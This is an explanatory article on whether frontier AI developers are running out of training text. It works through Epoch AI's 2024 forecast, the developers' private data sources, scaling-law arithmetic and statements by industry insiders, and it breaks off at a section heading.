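# Private training data at frontier AI developers and forecasts that AI will run out of data

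## What "running out of data" means and which data developers keep private

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by processing an enormous quantity of existing text. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have enlarged their training sets year after year. The supply of human-written text is limited, and researchers have tried to estimate when it will run out. The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public text, meaning human-written text that anyone can reach on the open web, at about 300 trillion tokens. They expected language models to have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032.

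Frontier AI developers train their models on public text, but also on conversations with users, archives they have licensed or bought, exercises written by paid specialists, and text from their own models. Nobody outside the companies can count this private data, and Villalobos and colleagues left it out of their estimate. Their forecast may therefore be right about the web and still be a poor guide to the models. How poor depends on what the private data consists of and what "running out" means.

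### How a model uses text

A token is the unit of text a model processes, either a short word or a piece of a longer one. One token is about 0.8 of an English word, so 300 trillion tokens are about 240 trillion words.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model goes through a very large corpus, repeatedly predicting the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections to make each prediction a little better. An encyclopaedia entry on tides is typical pretraining data. Given the words "the sea rises and falls twice a", the model should learn to favour "day". Nobody has to label the text, so developers can use ordinary web pages and train on trillions of tokens. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

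Post-training covers the later stages of training, which turn the pretrained model into a usable product. Some of its data consists of worked examples, such as a request to shorten a letter of complaint paired with a good short version written by a person. Other data consists of judgements about a model's responses. Anthropic's notice on model training describes how a model generates several responses to one prompt and human reviewers assess them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. A reviewer's judgement may be a single word, so the number of tokens is a poor measure of this data's value.

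Post-training also includes reinforcement learning on scored tasks. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and the training reinforces the strategies that scored well. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, give the example of a code repository with a failing test. The model has to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests to check whether they now pass. In another example, the model searches a replica of a holiday-rental website for the cheapest two-bedroom listing on certain dates. The industry calls this kind of simulated workspace an RL environment.

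In reinforcement learning, people write the task and the grader, and the model writes the rest, often at length. Several interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because training has nothing to reinforce when the model always fails or always succeeds. One short human-written task can yield a great deal of training text, so tokens are a much less natural measure of data supply for post-training than for pretraining.

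### Where private data comes from

Private data is data that a developer can train on but the public cannot obtain or inspect. The boundary between private and public text depends partly on what web crawlers can collect. Anthropic has stated that its crawler, ClaudeBot, does not access password-protected pages and respects site owners' "do not crawl" signals. This excludes forums that require a member login. A newspaper article that anyone can read, but whose publisher disallows crawlers, is harder to classify.

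Some text is in effect moving from the freely available stock into the category that developers must license. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led from MIT, looked at 14,000 web domains used in AI training sets and found owners restricting the use of their material, as Fortune (2025) reported. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, likewise sees access to digital information becoming more conditional.

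Private data has five main origins, and they differ in who can get hold of the data and in whether it can run out.

| Origin | Who can obtain it | Whether it is finite |
|---|---|---|
| User conversations and platform content | The company that runs the service, within its terms and privacy law | Finite on any given day, but users keep adding to it |
| Licensed archives | Any developer the owner accepts; several at once unless the licence is exclusive | Finite, apart from what the owner goes on producing |
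| Purchased or digitised material | The winning bidder for a company's records; anyone with the money to buy and scan books | Finite, though new sellers appear |
| Work by paid experts | Any developer that pays | No fixed stock; output depends on money, skilled people and quality control |
| Model-generated text | Any developer with a capable model | No fixed stock; computing power limits the quantity, and its usefulness varies by subject |

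The operator of a chatbot or a social network holds text that no rival can crawl. In *AI Is Taking What You Publish and What You Type*, Heffernan writes that LinkedIn trains its text-generating AI on members' profiles, posts, comments, group messages and AI prompts. The commentary was written for KXCO, which sells privately run AI and so stands to benefit from alarm about such practices. Some of this data overlaps with the web, since public posts may already have been crawled, though group messages almost certainly have not. Developers can also build training tasks from what their users do. Barber and Denain give the example of Cursor, which makes a code editor.

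Developers need the owner's permission to license an archive, and many owners hesitate to give it. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* points out that banks have years of lending decisions, fraud investigations and risk assessments. But a bank that shares these records may help a developer build a product that the bank's competitors can also buy. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from finance, biotechnology and energy companies, many of which do not trust the large developers with it.

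Outright purchases are rarer, at least in public. Google paid $10 million at auction for the internal business records of Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Mercor, a supplier of training data, had bid $7.5 million. The records include 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams chats and 30 million lines of code (ITPro, *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data*). A bankruptcy judge approved the sale on 17 November, after unions and more than 120 members of Congress had raised concerns about privacy (CNA, *US bankruptcy judge approves Spirit Airlines data sale to Google*). Google agreed to exclude employees' medical and disciplinary records, submit the de-identified data to an independent assessor and not try to re-identify anyone (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*).

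A company that sells its archive may not own everything in it. Mondaq's *Selling Company Data For AI Training* warns that a company's email and chat contain other firms' confidential information, and notes that a software vendor claimed some of Spirit's records as its own. Possession is less of a problem with printed books, since anyone can buy a copy. According to ITPro, Anthropic has been buying books from before 2022 to scan them.

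The remaining two kinds are in-house data, which a developer creates itself or has made to order. Firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing recruit the experts and sell the resulting tasks, charging four to five times the ordinary price for exclusive ones. Developers also run their own teams, partly to avoid paying the vendor's margin and partly, Barber and Denain found, to keep their training priorities confidential. Synthetic data is text that a model writes from scratch or by reworking existing text. A developer may also train one model on the outputs of another, a technique called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned smaller models on reasoning produced by its R1 model. Synthetic data is easiest to trust in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Bengio and colleagues warn that in creative writing or strategic planning,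 which have no such check, errors may compound as each generation of models trains on the output of the last.

### Exclusive data and undisclosed data

People who call a training set "closed" may mean that it is exclusive, so one developer has it and rivals cannot get it. They may also mean only that the developer does not disclose what it trained on, although others could obtain the same data and may already have it. The Spirit purchase is an example of exclusive data. The sale is public, including the losing bid, but only Google gets the records unless it passes them on, which the terms allow. An RL environment that a vendor sells to several developers is undisclosed but not exclusive, since competitors train on the same tasks while outsiders may never learn that it exists.

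A secret corpus may even consist largely of public text. OpenAI published the composition of the training data for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and Heffernan notes that 60 per cent of the mix was filtered pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. If OpenAI had kept this secret, the training set would have been closed to outsiders even though any competitor could have collected most of the same pages. Books are a less clear case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sources in 2021 and 2022. The company had not publicized the downloads, but it did not have exclusive access to the files.

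This distinction matters for the forecasts because data adds to the supply that Villalobos and colleagues estimated only if it lies outside the public stock. A developer's failure to disclose its sources is no evidence that its data does. Whether one developer has exclusive access matters more for competition, since an archive that all developers can license adds as much to the total supply as one that a single company owns.

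### Three claims about running out

Early in 2025 Elon Musk said that AI developers had exhausted all human data for training, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* rejects the whole narrative as the wrong way to think about what is happening. The two sides are not always disputing the same proposition. At least three are in circulation:

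1. One training run will use all public text.
2. Pretraining will improve models more slowly for lack of text.
3. AI capabilities will improve more slowly.

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the Epoch estimate, argued in an interview with Fortune (2024) that developers who hit a limit on data can no longer scale up their models efficiently, and that scaling had probably been the most important source of better capabilities. His argument is sound if the second premise holds, but that premise describes the years up to 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, though larger initial training runs continue to help.

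The first two claims can be true while the third is false. Suppose that in 2028 a developer trains a model on the entire usable stock of public text, which makes the first claim true. A year later the developer has ten times the computing power but no new public text, so it trains a larger model on the same corpus. This still brings some gain. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that growing the model on fixed data can be equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in training with ample data, before the benefit levels off. But the gain is smaller than it would have been with more text, so the second claim is also true. The developer then post-trains the new model on fifty thousand new programming tasks with automatic graders. The model can now repair software faults that its predecessor could not, and the improvement is larger than the previous year's, so the third claim is false, at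 least for programming.

It is harder to say whether the claim would also be false for legal advice or biology. Most of the evidence for gains from training models to reason comes from mathematics and programming, and Bengio and colleagues say experts disagree about how far those gains will carry over to other fields.

The claims can also come true in a different order. If enough publishers shut out crawlers, pretraining could slow down while a large part of the public stock remained unused. A shortage of chips, electricity or investment could also slow progress while plenty of text was still available. The Epoch forecast concerns the first claim. Epoch wrote that full use of public text would not necessarily halt progress. It thought that progress beyond 2030 would require new techniques, but expected the effort to find them to succeed. Pablo Villalobos, the lead author, told *Nature* that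 he did not think anyone at the large AI companies was panicking.

### When a limit binds

Nobody disputes that the stock of public text is finite. The disagreement is over whether this limit is binding, meaning that developers could build better models now if they had more text. A simple test is to imagine that a frontier developer received another 100 trillion tokens of good human-written text tomorrow, free of charge and without legal trouble. If its next model would be appreciably better, the limit is binding. A developer that can only afford to train on 30 trillion tokens and already has 60 trillion of equal quality would gain nothing from the extra text.

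Whether a developer has run out of data is usually a matter of degree, because better text would nearly always help. The answer may also vary by subject or language. For example, current models perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data, and more text in those languages would plausibly help even if more English would not. The answer may also vary by developer, since a company with hundreds of millions of users has sources of data that a newcomer lacks.

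There are three competing views on whether the supply of public text limits AI developers. The first is that it already does, and developers are getting less out of pretraining than they would with more human writing. The second is that private and generated data remove the limit, because developers can collect or generate what the web no longer supplies. The third is that the limit has moved, because public text matters less than it did and progress now depends on expert work, graded tasks and company records that developers must pay for.

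## How the forecast for public text is computed and what it leaves out

All three views start from the Epoch forecast, either to build on it or to dispute it. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much public text exists and how much the largest training runs use, then projected both forward. Because the supply of text grows slowly and training sets have grown fast, the two projections eventually meet, and the forecast is the year in which they do.

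The arithmetic is simple enough to redo by hand. Doing so shows that the forecast date depends more on how fast training sets grow than on the size of the stock of public text, though the size of the stock gets most of the attention.

### Counting the text on the web

The supply estimate multiplies three factors, with a fourth for growth:

stock in year *y* = web pages × bytes per page × tokens per byte × (1 + *g*)^(*y* − 2024)

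A byte is a unit of computer storage that holds about one character of English text, and *g* is the yearly growth rate of the total.

The number of pages is the hardest factor to estimate because nobody keeps a register of the web. Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index, the catalogue of pages its search engine can return, as a stand-in for the web. To estimate the index's size, they chose 100 words, from common to rare, and measured the share of pages in a large web sample that contain each word. They then looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages.

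Estimates based on the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Result counts from Google's interface for programmers were about twice those from its ordinary search page for the same words, and the forecast uses the higher counts.

The other two factors are known more precisely. Judging by Common Crawl, the average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. The central values give 250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token, or roughly 440 trillion tokens. The published figure is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. It comes from a simulation that draws each factor at random from its range, and is presumably higher because some of the ranges are lopsided.

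Villalobos and colleagues made two further estimates that put this one in context.

| Body of text | Central estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% interval | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 | The archive's pages, about 75 billion unique addresses |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 | Pages that Google's search engine can return |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 | Everything users have uploaded, including text behind logins |

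The whole-web figure is based on the number of internet users rather than web pages. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled this estimate to the number of users in each of the other years, and added up the years. Much of that text is not public, so they treat the total as an upper bound on the indexed web.

The growth rate *g* is uncertain. Google's index, as measured by the word-counting method, has not grown over the past decade, although people add pages every day. Dead links may cancel out much of the growth, since studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Google may also hold its index to a fixed size to save money, or the method may miss growth outside the West. Villalobos and colleagues assumed growth of 0% to 10% a year. The choice hardly affects the result, because raising the rate from 10%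 to 20% for a whole decade would multiply the stock by about 2.4, which is how much training sets have been growing every year.

### From raw text to usable text

Much of the web consists of duplicated pages, advertising boilerplate and lists of keywords, and models improve when developers remove it from the training data. The forecast assumes that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text without significantly harming the model.

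The range of 10% to 40% is a judgement based on a few experiments. Penedo and colleagues built a dataset of five trillion tokens from Common Crawl by removing duplicates and filtering the rest, and models trained on it did better than models trained on hand-picked collections. Marion and colleagues kept 20% of the raw crawl after ordinary filtering, then got their best result by discarding the worse half of that, which left a tenth of the crawl. Villalobos and colleagues describe their range as a share of deduplicated text, but they apply it to a raw count of pages. If the range does refer to deduplicated text, the stock is somewhat smaller than they estimate.

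The next adjustment raises the estimate instead. Developers can train on the same text for more than one pass, or epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues had found that repeating a dataset can help as much as making it 3 to 15 times larger, with each further pass adding less. Reaching the upper end would take far more passes than the one to four that developers typically make, so Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at a factor of five.

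The quality cut keeps about a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens, which leaves about 100 trillion. Counting those three times to account for repetition gives about 300 trillion, Epoch's central estimate of the effective stock. The 90% interval runs from 100 to 1,000 trillion, and most of that width comes from uncertainty in the page count. The upper end of the page count's range is twelve times its lower end, compared with four times for the quality cut and less than twice for repetition.

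The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens represents roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens, each counted about three times. A developer that used each token only once would run out after about 100 trillion.

### How fast training sets grow

For the demand side, Villalobos and colleagues collected the dataset sizes of around 80 language models from papers published between 2010 and 2024. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size against time. The slope corresponds to growth of 2.4 times a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 3.0. The largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Databricks reportedly used 12 trillion for its model DBRX, and Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3. Extending the trend from there gives:

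*D*(*y*) = 10 trillion × 2.4^(*y* − 2024)

By this formula, a training set would exceed 1,000 trillion tokens before the end of the decade. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that the trend could continue for long, because it had depended on rapid growth in computing power, which chip production, electricity and money will eventually limit. They therefore made a second projection that calculates dataset size from the available computing power.

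This second projection rests on two regularities. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, a parameter being one of the adjustable numbers inside the model. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, the total computation is *C* = 6*ND*. The other regularity is the result of the 2022 Chinchilla study, in which Hoffmann and colleagues found that a given computing budget yields the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. That makes *N* equal to *D*/20. Substituting it into the first equation and solving for *D* gives:

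*D* = √(20*C* / 6)

The amount of text needed grows with the square root of computing power, so a hundredfold increase in computing power requires only ten times as much text. A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about the estimated scale of GPT-4, would need 13 trillion tokens. A run with a thousand times as many operations would need about 410 trillion.

More recent figures suggest that the two methods still agree. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. The square root of five is about 2.2, which is close to the average 2.5-fold annual growth they report for datasets.

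The final projection gives each method equal weight:

*F*(*D*) = ½ [*F*(historical) + *F*(compute-based)]

Here *F* is the cumulative distribution, the probability that the dataset in a given year is no larger than a given size. In effect, half of the simulated futures follow the historical trend and half follow the supply of computing power. The two projections are nearly identical until about 2030, after which the compute-based one slows down. Villalobos and colleagues weighted them equally as a compromise, because they considered the historical trend simpler but hard to reconcile with the limits on computing power.

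### Where the lines cross

Epoch's median crossing year is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

A single formula comes close to the same median. If a quantity grows by a factor of *r* each year, it takes ln(*S*/*D*) ÷ ln(*r*) years to rise from *D* to *S*, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2.4 times a year, the thirtyfold increase from 10 trillion to 300 trillion takes 3.40 ÷ 0.875, or about 3.9 years. Starting in 2024, that leads to 2028.

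The median forecast assumes that developers follow the Chinchilla ratio, but many do not. For the same training budget, a smaller model trained on more text is somewhat weaker but cheaper to run, which matters to a company answering millions of questions a day. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the Chinchilla ratio. Villalobos and colleagues consider fivefold overtraining a reasonable assumption for the largest models. For a given computing budget, this requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. That is roughly one year's growth, so the crossing moves from 2028 to 2027. Hundredfold overtraining would need ten times as much text and would have moved the crossing to 2025.

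The fivefold figure has a weaker basis than the rest of the forecast. It comes from an economic model of a profit-maximising developer whose customers buy more when its AI models are better and less when prices are higher. Villalobos and colleagues had no measurements of how strongly customers respond, so they tried several values, which gave results ranging from almost no overtraining to a hundredfold. They kept the Chinchilla ratio for their main forecast partly because developers normally reserve heavy overtraining for smaller models.

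### Why the growth of demand matters more than the stock

Suppose developers had ten times as much usable text as Epoch estimates, 3,000 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion, for instance because of large private archives. By the same formula, training sets growing 2.4 times a year would go from 300 trillion tokens to 3,000 trillion in 2.6 years. If they grew only 1.5 times a year, this would take 5.7 years.

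| Yearly growth of training sets | Years from 10 to 300 trillion tokens | Years from 10 to 3,000 trillion tokens | Time gained from ten times the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 8.4 | 14.1 | 5.7 |
| 1.9 times | 5.3 | 8.9 | 3.6 |
| 2.4 times | 3.9 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| 3.0 times | 3.1 | 5.2 | 2.1 |

In the first column of results, where no new text is added, a fall in growth from 2.4 to 1.5 times a year delays the crossing by four and a half years. At the old rate, a tenfold increase in the stock would delay it by less than that, and doubling the stock would delay it by less than ten months.

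Villalobos and colleagues reached a similar result for non-public text. They estimated that social platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, which could bring the raw total to about three quadrillion. Adding all of it would delay the crossing by about a year and a half. They thought even this was too generous, because using the text would gravely violate privacy, its quality is probably low, and competing companies hold it. The number of tokens in private text is too small to postpone the limit for decades if training sets keep growing at anything like the recent rate.

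Training sets might grow more slowly if computing power becomes harder to buy, or if developers put more of it into post-training, which needs far less human text for each hour of computation. Outsiders can check the supply side of the forecast far more easily than the demand side. Anyone can sample the web and dispute the 510 trillion figure, but outsiders can't measure how fast frontier training sets are growing unless developers publish their sizes.

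### The 2022 forecast and its revision

Epoch has had to revise its forecast date once. In 2022, its researchers predicted that language models would use up all high-quality text by 2024. They assumed that high-quality data was a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers, and they estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues attribute the revision to two newer findings. The first is that carefully filtered web text can match or beat the curated collections. Because the web is so much larger, this raised their estimate of the high-quality stock fivefold. The second finding, from the research on repeated training, raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five. Applying both increases to the old figure gives 100 to 250 trillion tokens, a little under the new central estimate of 300 trillion.

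The estimated stock thus grew thirtyfold, and the forecast moved by four years, as the formula predicts at a growth rate of 2.4 times a year. Developers had in any case passed the old estimate. Meta trained Llama 3 on 50% more text than the 2022 paper's figure for the world's entire high-quality stock.

The estimated stock grew thirtyfold because researchers changed their minds about which text is usable and how often it can be used, not because the web grew that much. They could change their minds again. If large models benefit less from repetition than the experiments suggest, the effective stock would shrink towards 100 trillion tokens and the crossing would come a little over a year earlier. Better filters that kept more of the discarded text would delay it by a similar amount. The revision is a reason to distrust any single date, but it gives little support to the idea that the date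 can be pushed back indefinitely, since a thirtyfold correction delayed it by only four years.

Epoch does not appear to have revised the forecast since. Its page on the subject still gave the 2024 figures in May 2026.

### Ten trillion tokens or 300 trillion

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) gives a very different number. It estimates that the public internet holds about 10¹³ (10 trillion) tokens of high-quality text and says that models already train on datasets approaching this limit, which would mean that public text has nearly run out.

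Their source is *Position*, the version of Epoch's own paper published at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. But its abstract gives the same range of 2026 to 2032, so Epoch did not publish two conflicting forecasts. The figure of 10 trillion appears elsewhere in Epoch's work, both as the abandoned 2022 estimate of high-quality text and as the approximate size of the largest training sets in 2024. The Safety Report most likely carried over one of these.

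A stricter definition could also produce a figure of this size. A tenth of the 130 trillion tokens in Common Crawl, used only once, comes to 13 trillion. Epoch reaches 300 trillion by starting from the whole indexed web, keeping a larger share of it and counting the text it keeps about three times. Ten trillion could be a reasonable estimate of the excellent text in Common Crawl, but forecasting when training runs will need more text than the web can supply requires the larger figure.

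The smaller estimate, 10 trillion tokens, is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the Safety Report. The report cites forecasts that the largest training runs of 2030 could use 125 times as much computation before energy, chips or data became a hard limit, and it says that the largest runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations. By the Chinchilla formula, a run 125 times that size would need about 200 trillion tokens, which is twenty times the smaller estimate but within the larger one of 300 trillion. The larger estimate is the better one for forecasting when training will reach the limit of the stock, though its uncertainty interval spans a factor of ten.

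### What the forecast leaves out

Epoch counts any page that Google indexes as part of the stock, whether or not its owner lets AI developers use it. This includes articles from a newspaper that allows Google's search crawler but blocks the crawlers that collect training data. If owners blocked AI developers from using half of the usable text, the forecast date would move about ten months earlier. Such restrictions matter a good deal to publishers and small developers, but they shift the date no more than the other changes to the stock do.

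The forecast also leaves out images and video. Villalobos and colleagues converted them into text at about 30 tokens for each image or second of video, a midpoint between an estimated minimum of three tokens per image and the hundreds that image models use. This gave about 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. Counted in full and added to the indexed web, these tokens would delay the date when data runs out by a little over a year and a half. If the useful part of a video is mostly the speech, the video figure is several times too high, because people speak at no more than four or five tokens a second. Bengio and colleagues give a higher range for video, 1,000 to 10,000 trillion tokens, but they also see quality as the problem, since a video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph.

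The forecast also assumes that nobody pays for new text on a large scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and that their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. At that cost, the assumption is sound for pretraining. But the expert-written tasks used in post-training contain so few tokens that they would barely change a forecast that counts tokens, even if they accounted for most of a new model's improvement.

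More seriously, the forecast leaves out the possibility that models may come to need less text. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Some of that reduction comes from learning more from the same data, though Villalobos and colleagues could not say how much. If the text needed for a given result fell by a factor of 1.6 each year, developers could keep improving their models at the old pace while their training sets grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, and the crossing would move from 2028 to 2032. If they instead kept enlarging their datasets as before, the crossing would stay at 2028 and models would improve faster.

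Finally, the demand curve leaves out some of the most important models. Villalobos and colleagues excluded GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from the fit because OpenAI and Google did not report the sizes of their datasets. To check whether the omission was likely to distort the result, they used the models' estimated computation and the Chinchilla ratio to infer datasets of about 13 trillion tokens, in line with the largest ones on their list. But the developers did not disclose whether they followed that ratio. With fivefold overtraining, the same computation would imply 29 trillion tokens, and starting the projection from there would bring the crossing forward by more than a year.

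The same doubt applies to the growth rate, which affects the date more. Villalobos and colleagues fitted it to models whose developers disclosed their datasets. If training sets at developers that don't disclose them have grown 3.0-fold a year since 2024, the crossing comes in 2027. If they have grown 1.5-fold a year, it comes in 2032. If the 2.4-fold trend continued, the largest training sets would hold roughly 75 trillion tokens by the autumn of 2026. Outsiders could check this if each frontier developer published the size of its largest training set.

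## The case that the limit on public text already binds

Frontier developers rarely publish the sizes of their training sets, but several people who have built or financed leading models have said text is running short. Ilya Sutskever said so in December 2024, Elon Musk in January 2025, members of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team in April 2025, and Sebastian Borgeaud, who led pretraining for Google's Gemini 3, in December 2025. Some of them could see private data that outsiders cannot. If they still met a limit, the existence of private data does not show that the limit is gone.

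Their claim can be true even if much of the text on the web is still unused, because a limit can bind well before the 2028 crossing in Epoch's forecast.

### Why larger models need more text

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described pretraining as a recipe that combines computing power, data and a neural network of a certain size. A company that scales up the recipe knows it will get a better model, so scaling is a low-risk investment. The recipe works less well when the supply of one ingredient stops growing.

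The Chinchilla study expressed this as a formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. *N* and *D* are the numbers of parameters and tokens, as before, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Adding parameters shrinks the middle term, and adding tokens shrinks the last one. If *D* stays fixed, the loss can't fall below *E* + *B*/*D*^β, however many chips the developer buys.

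Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*, and their values show how quickly a shortage of text would affect a developer. Suppose a developer starts with 15 trillion tokens and 20 tokens per parameter, then increases its computing power tenfold three times. The table compares how much loss falls if the developer can add text in proportion and if it must put all the extra computation into a larger model.

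| Increase in computing power | Fall in loss, text growing | Fall in loss, text fixed | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenfold | 0.0226 | 0.0197 | 87% |
| Second tenfold | 0.0150 | 0.0088 | 59% |
| Third tenfold | 0.0100 | 0.0040 | 40% |

A developer might barely notice the shortage at first but would lose more than half of the gain by the third step. Bengio and colleagues report that computation grows fivefold a year, and at that rate each step takes about 17 months. Repeating the text would reduce the loss somewhat, since the calculation assumes training on each token only once.

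The supply of text cannot keep up with this growth. Computing power that grows fivefold a year increases 125-fold in three years, and compute-optimal training would then need about 11 times as much text. The web would grow by only a third in that time, even at 10% a year, the top of Epoch's range.

There may be enough private data to fill the gap, but it would also have to be as varied as the web. An airline's emails or a bank's lending records cover a narrow range of subjects. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the OpenAI team's discussion, records the view that better pretraining raises a model's intelligence broadly, while training in reasoning may help mainly in particular fields. The notes attribute this to the breadth of pretraining data, which lets a model find connections between distant subjects. On this view, a trillion tokens of similar business emails would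 be a poor substitute for a trillion tokens of varied web text.

### What the insiders said

Sutskever spoke of "peak data" at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he said that pretraining as we know it "will unquestionably end" because computing power is growing but data is not, since "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel and said it had run out.

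A year later he was more cautious. He told Patel that pretraining will run out of data "at some point". He also said, based on what people were saying on Twitter, that Google appeared to have found a way to get more out of pretraining.

Musk made his claim in an interview with Mark Penn, the head of the marketing company Stagwell. Nairametrics (2025) quotes him as saying that AI developers had run out of "the entire internet, all books ever written, and all interesting videos". According to Fortune, he said this had happened "basically last year". Taken literally, the claim is very hard to believe, because even Llama 3's training set was only about 3% of Epoch's raw estimate for the indexed web. Musk may have meant that developers had used the best material, but he didn't say so. He also didn't mention private data, although he controlled both an AI company and the social network X.

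OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025, and some of the people who trained it discussed the work in a recording that April. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes one of them as saying that OpenAI's research had been largely "compute-constrained" up to and including GPT-4. From GPT-4.5 on, the speaker said, the team was "much more data bound", though only "for some aspects of the data". Deciphr AI quotes a broader statement from the same discussion: "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce."

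This could plausibly happen three years before Epoch's crossing. The team said that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase, so the half-step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 implied a tenfold one. Common estimates put GPT-4's training run at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the Chinchilla ratio, a run ten times that size needs about 26 trillion tokens, or 1.7 times what Meta used for Llama 3. Epoch's estimate of the usable web, roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens, would still cover that. But the estimate treats all text above a quality threshold as equally good, and developers presumably use the best text first, so a developer can run short of excellent text on mathematics or medicine while it still has plenty of mediocre text.

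Borgeaud said that developers had been able to treat data as unlimited and were now moving into a period in which data was limited. His statement carries the most weight of the four because he had just led the pretraining of one of the strongest models, at a company with an enormous private store of text and video, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

### How much the testimony proves

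The argument from these statements is that people at OpenAI and Google knew what private data their employers could use for training and still said that data had become a limit on pretraining. On this reasoning, the private data available to those companies in 2025 had not been enough to remove that limit.

The conclusion is sound, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the OpenAI team and Borgeaud. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, seven months before his speech, and by late 2025 he was relying partly on social media for news of what the large developers were doing. Musk's statement is too broad to be much evidence about any particular training set.

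Also, the testimony shows only that private data did not keep pace with computing power, not how much private data the companies had. "Data bound" describes the amount of data relative to computing power. A company could double its supply of text with private archives and still become data-bound if its computing power grew tenfold, because compute-optimal training would then call for more than three times as much text.

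Companies also do not train on everything they hold. According to Lockwood, the OpenAI team kept the company's own code out of the training data to use as a test, which the team called its best. The code had never appeared on the web, so a model that predicted it well could not simply have memorised it. Other private data may be off limits for legal reasons or because customers would object. A developer might have permission to use some of these records in a decade, and a statement from 2025 cannot rule that out.

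The insiders may also have been describing a weakness in how models learn. Deciphr AI quotes a member of the OpenAI team as saying that a GPT model makes spectacular use of data but that there is "a ceiling to how deep of an insight it can gain" from it. People need far less text than models do. Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he considered the most fundamental problem. More text would still help these models, so the limit binds, but a better learning method would also relax the limit.

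The OpenAI team expected such improvements to come in small steps, "10% here, 20% there". Assuming each step is equivalent to having that much more text, if computing power grew fivefold in a year and the web did not grow, a developer would need about five gains of 20% that year, or nine of 10%, to compensate. That rate is demanding but not absurd for companies with hundreds of researchers. One member of the team thought it foolish to predict that progress would hit a limit.

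Some of the speakers also had a stake in whether pretraining was reaching its limits. Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion, and he told Patel the company was trying something different from its competitors. If scaling up pretraining still worked as well as before, investors would have less reason to back him. He also said he had ideas about how machines could learn as efficiently as people but could not discuss them. He may still be right about the data, but his interest is a reason to give more weight to Borgeaud, whose employer had just had success with pretraining.

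A developer may also move away from pretraining to save money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With newer post-training techniques, the same $2 million could give the same performance after only $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Even a developer with unlimited text would want that saving, so OpenAI's turn towards post-training is weak evidence of a shortage. Epoch AI adds that the saving does not fully explain the choice, since OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5.

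### A limit that coincides with progress

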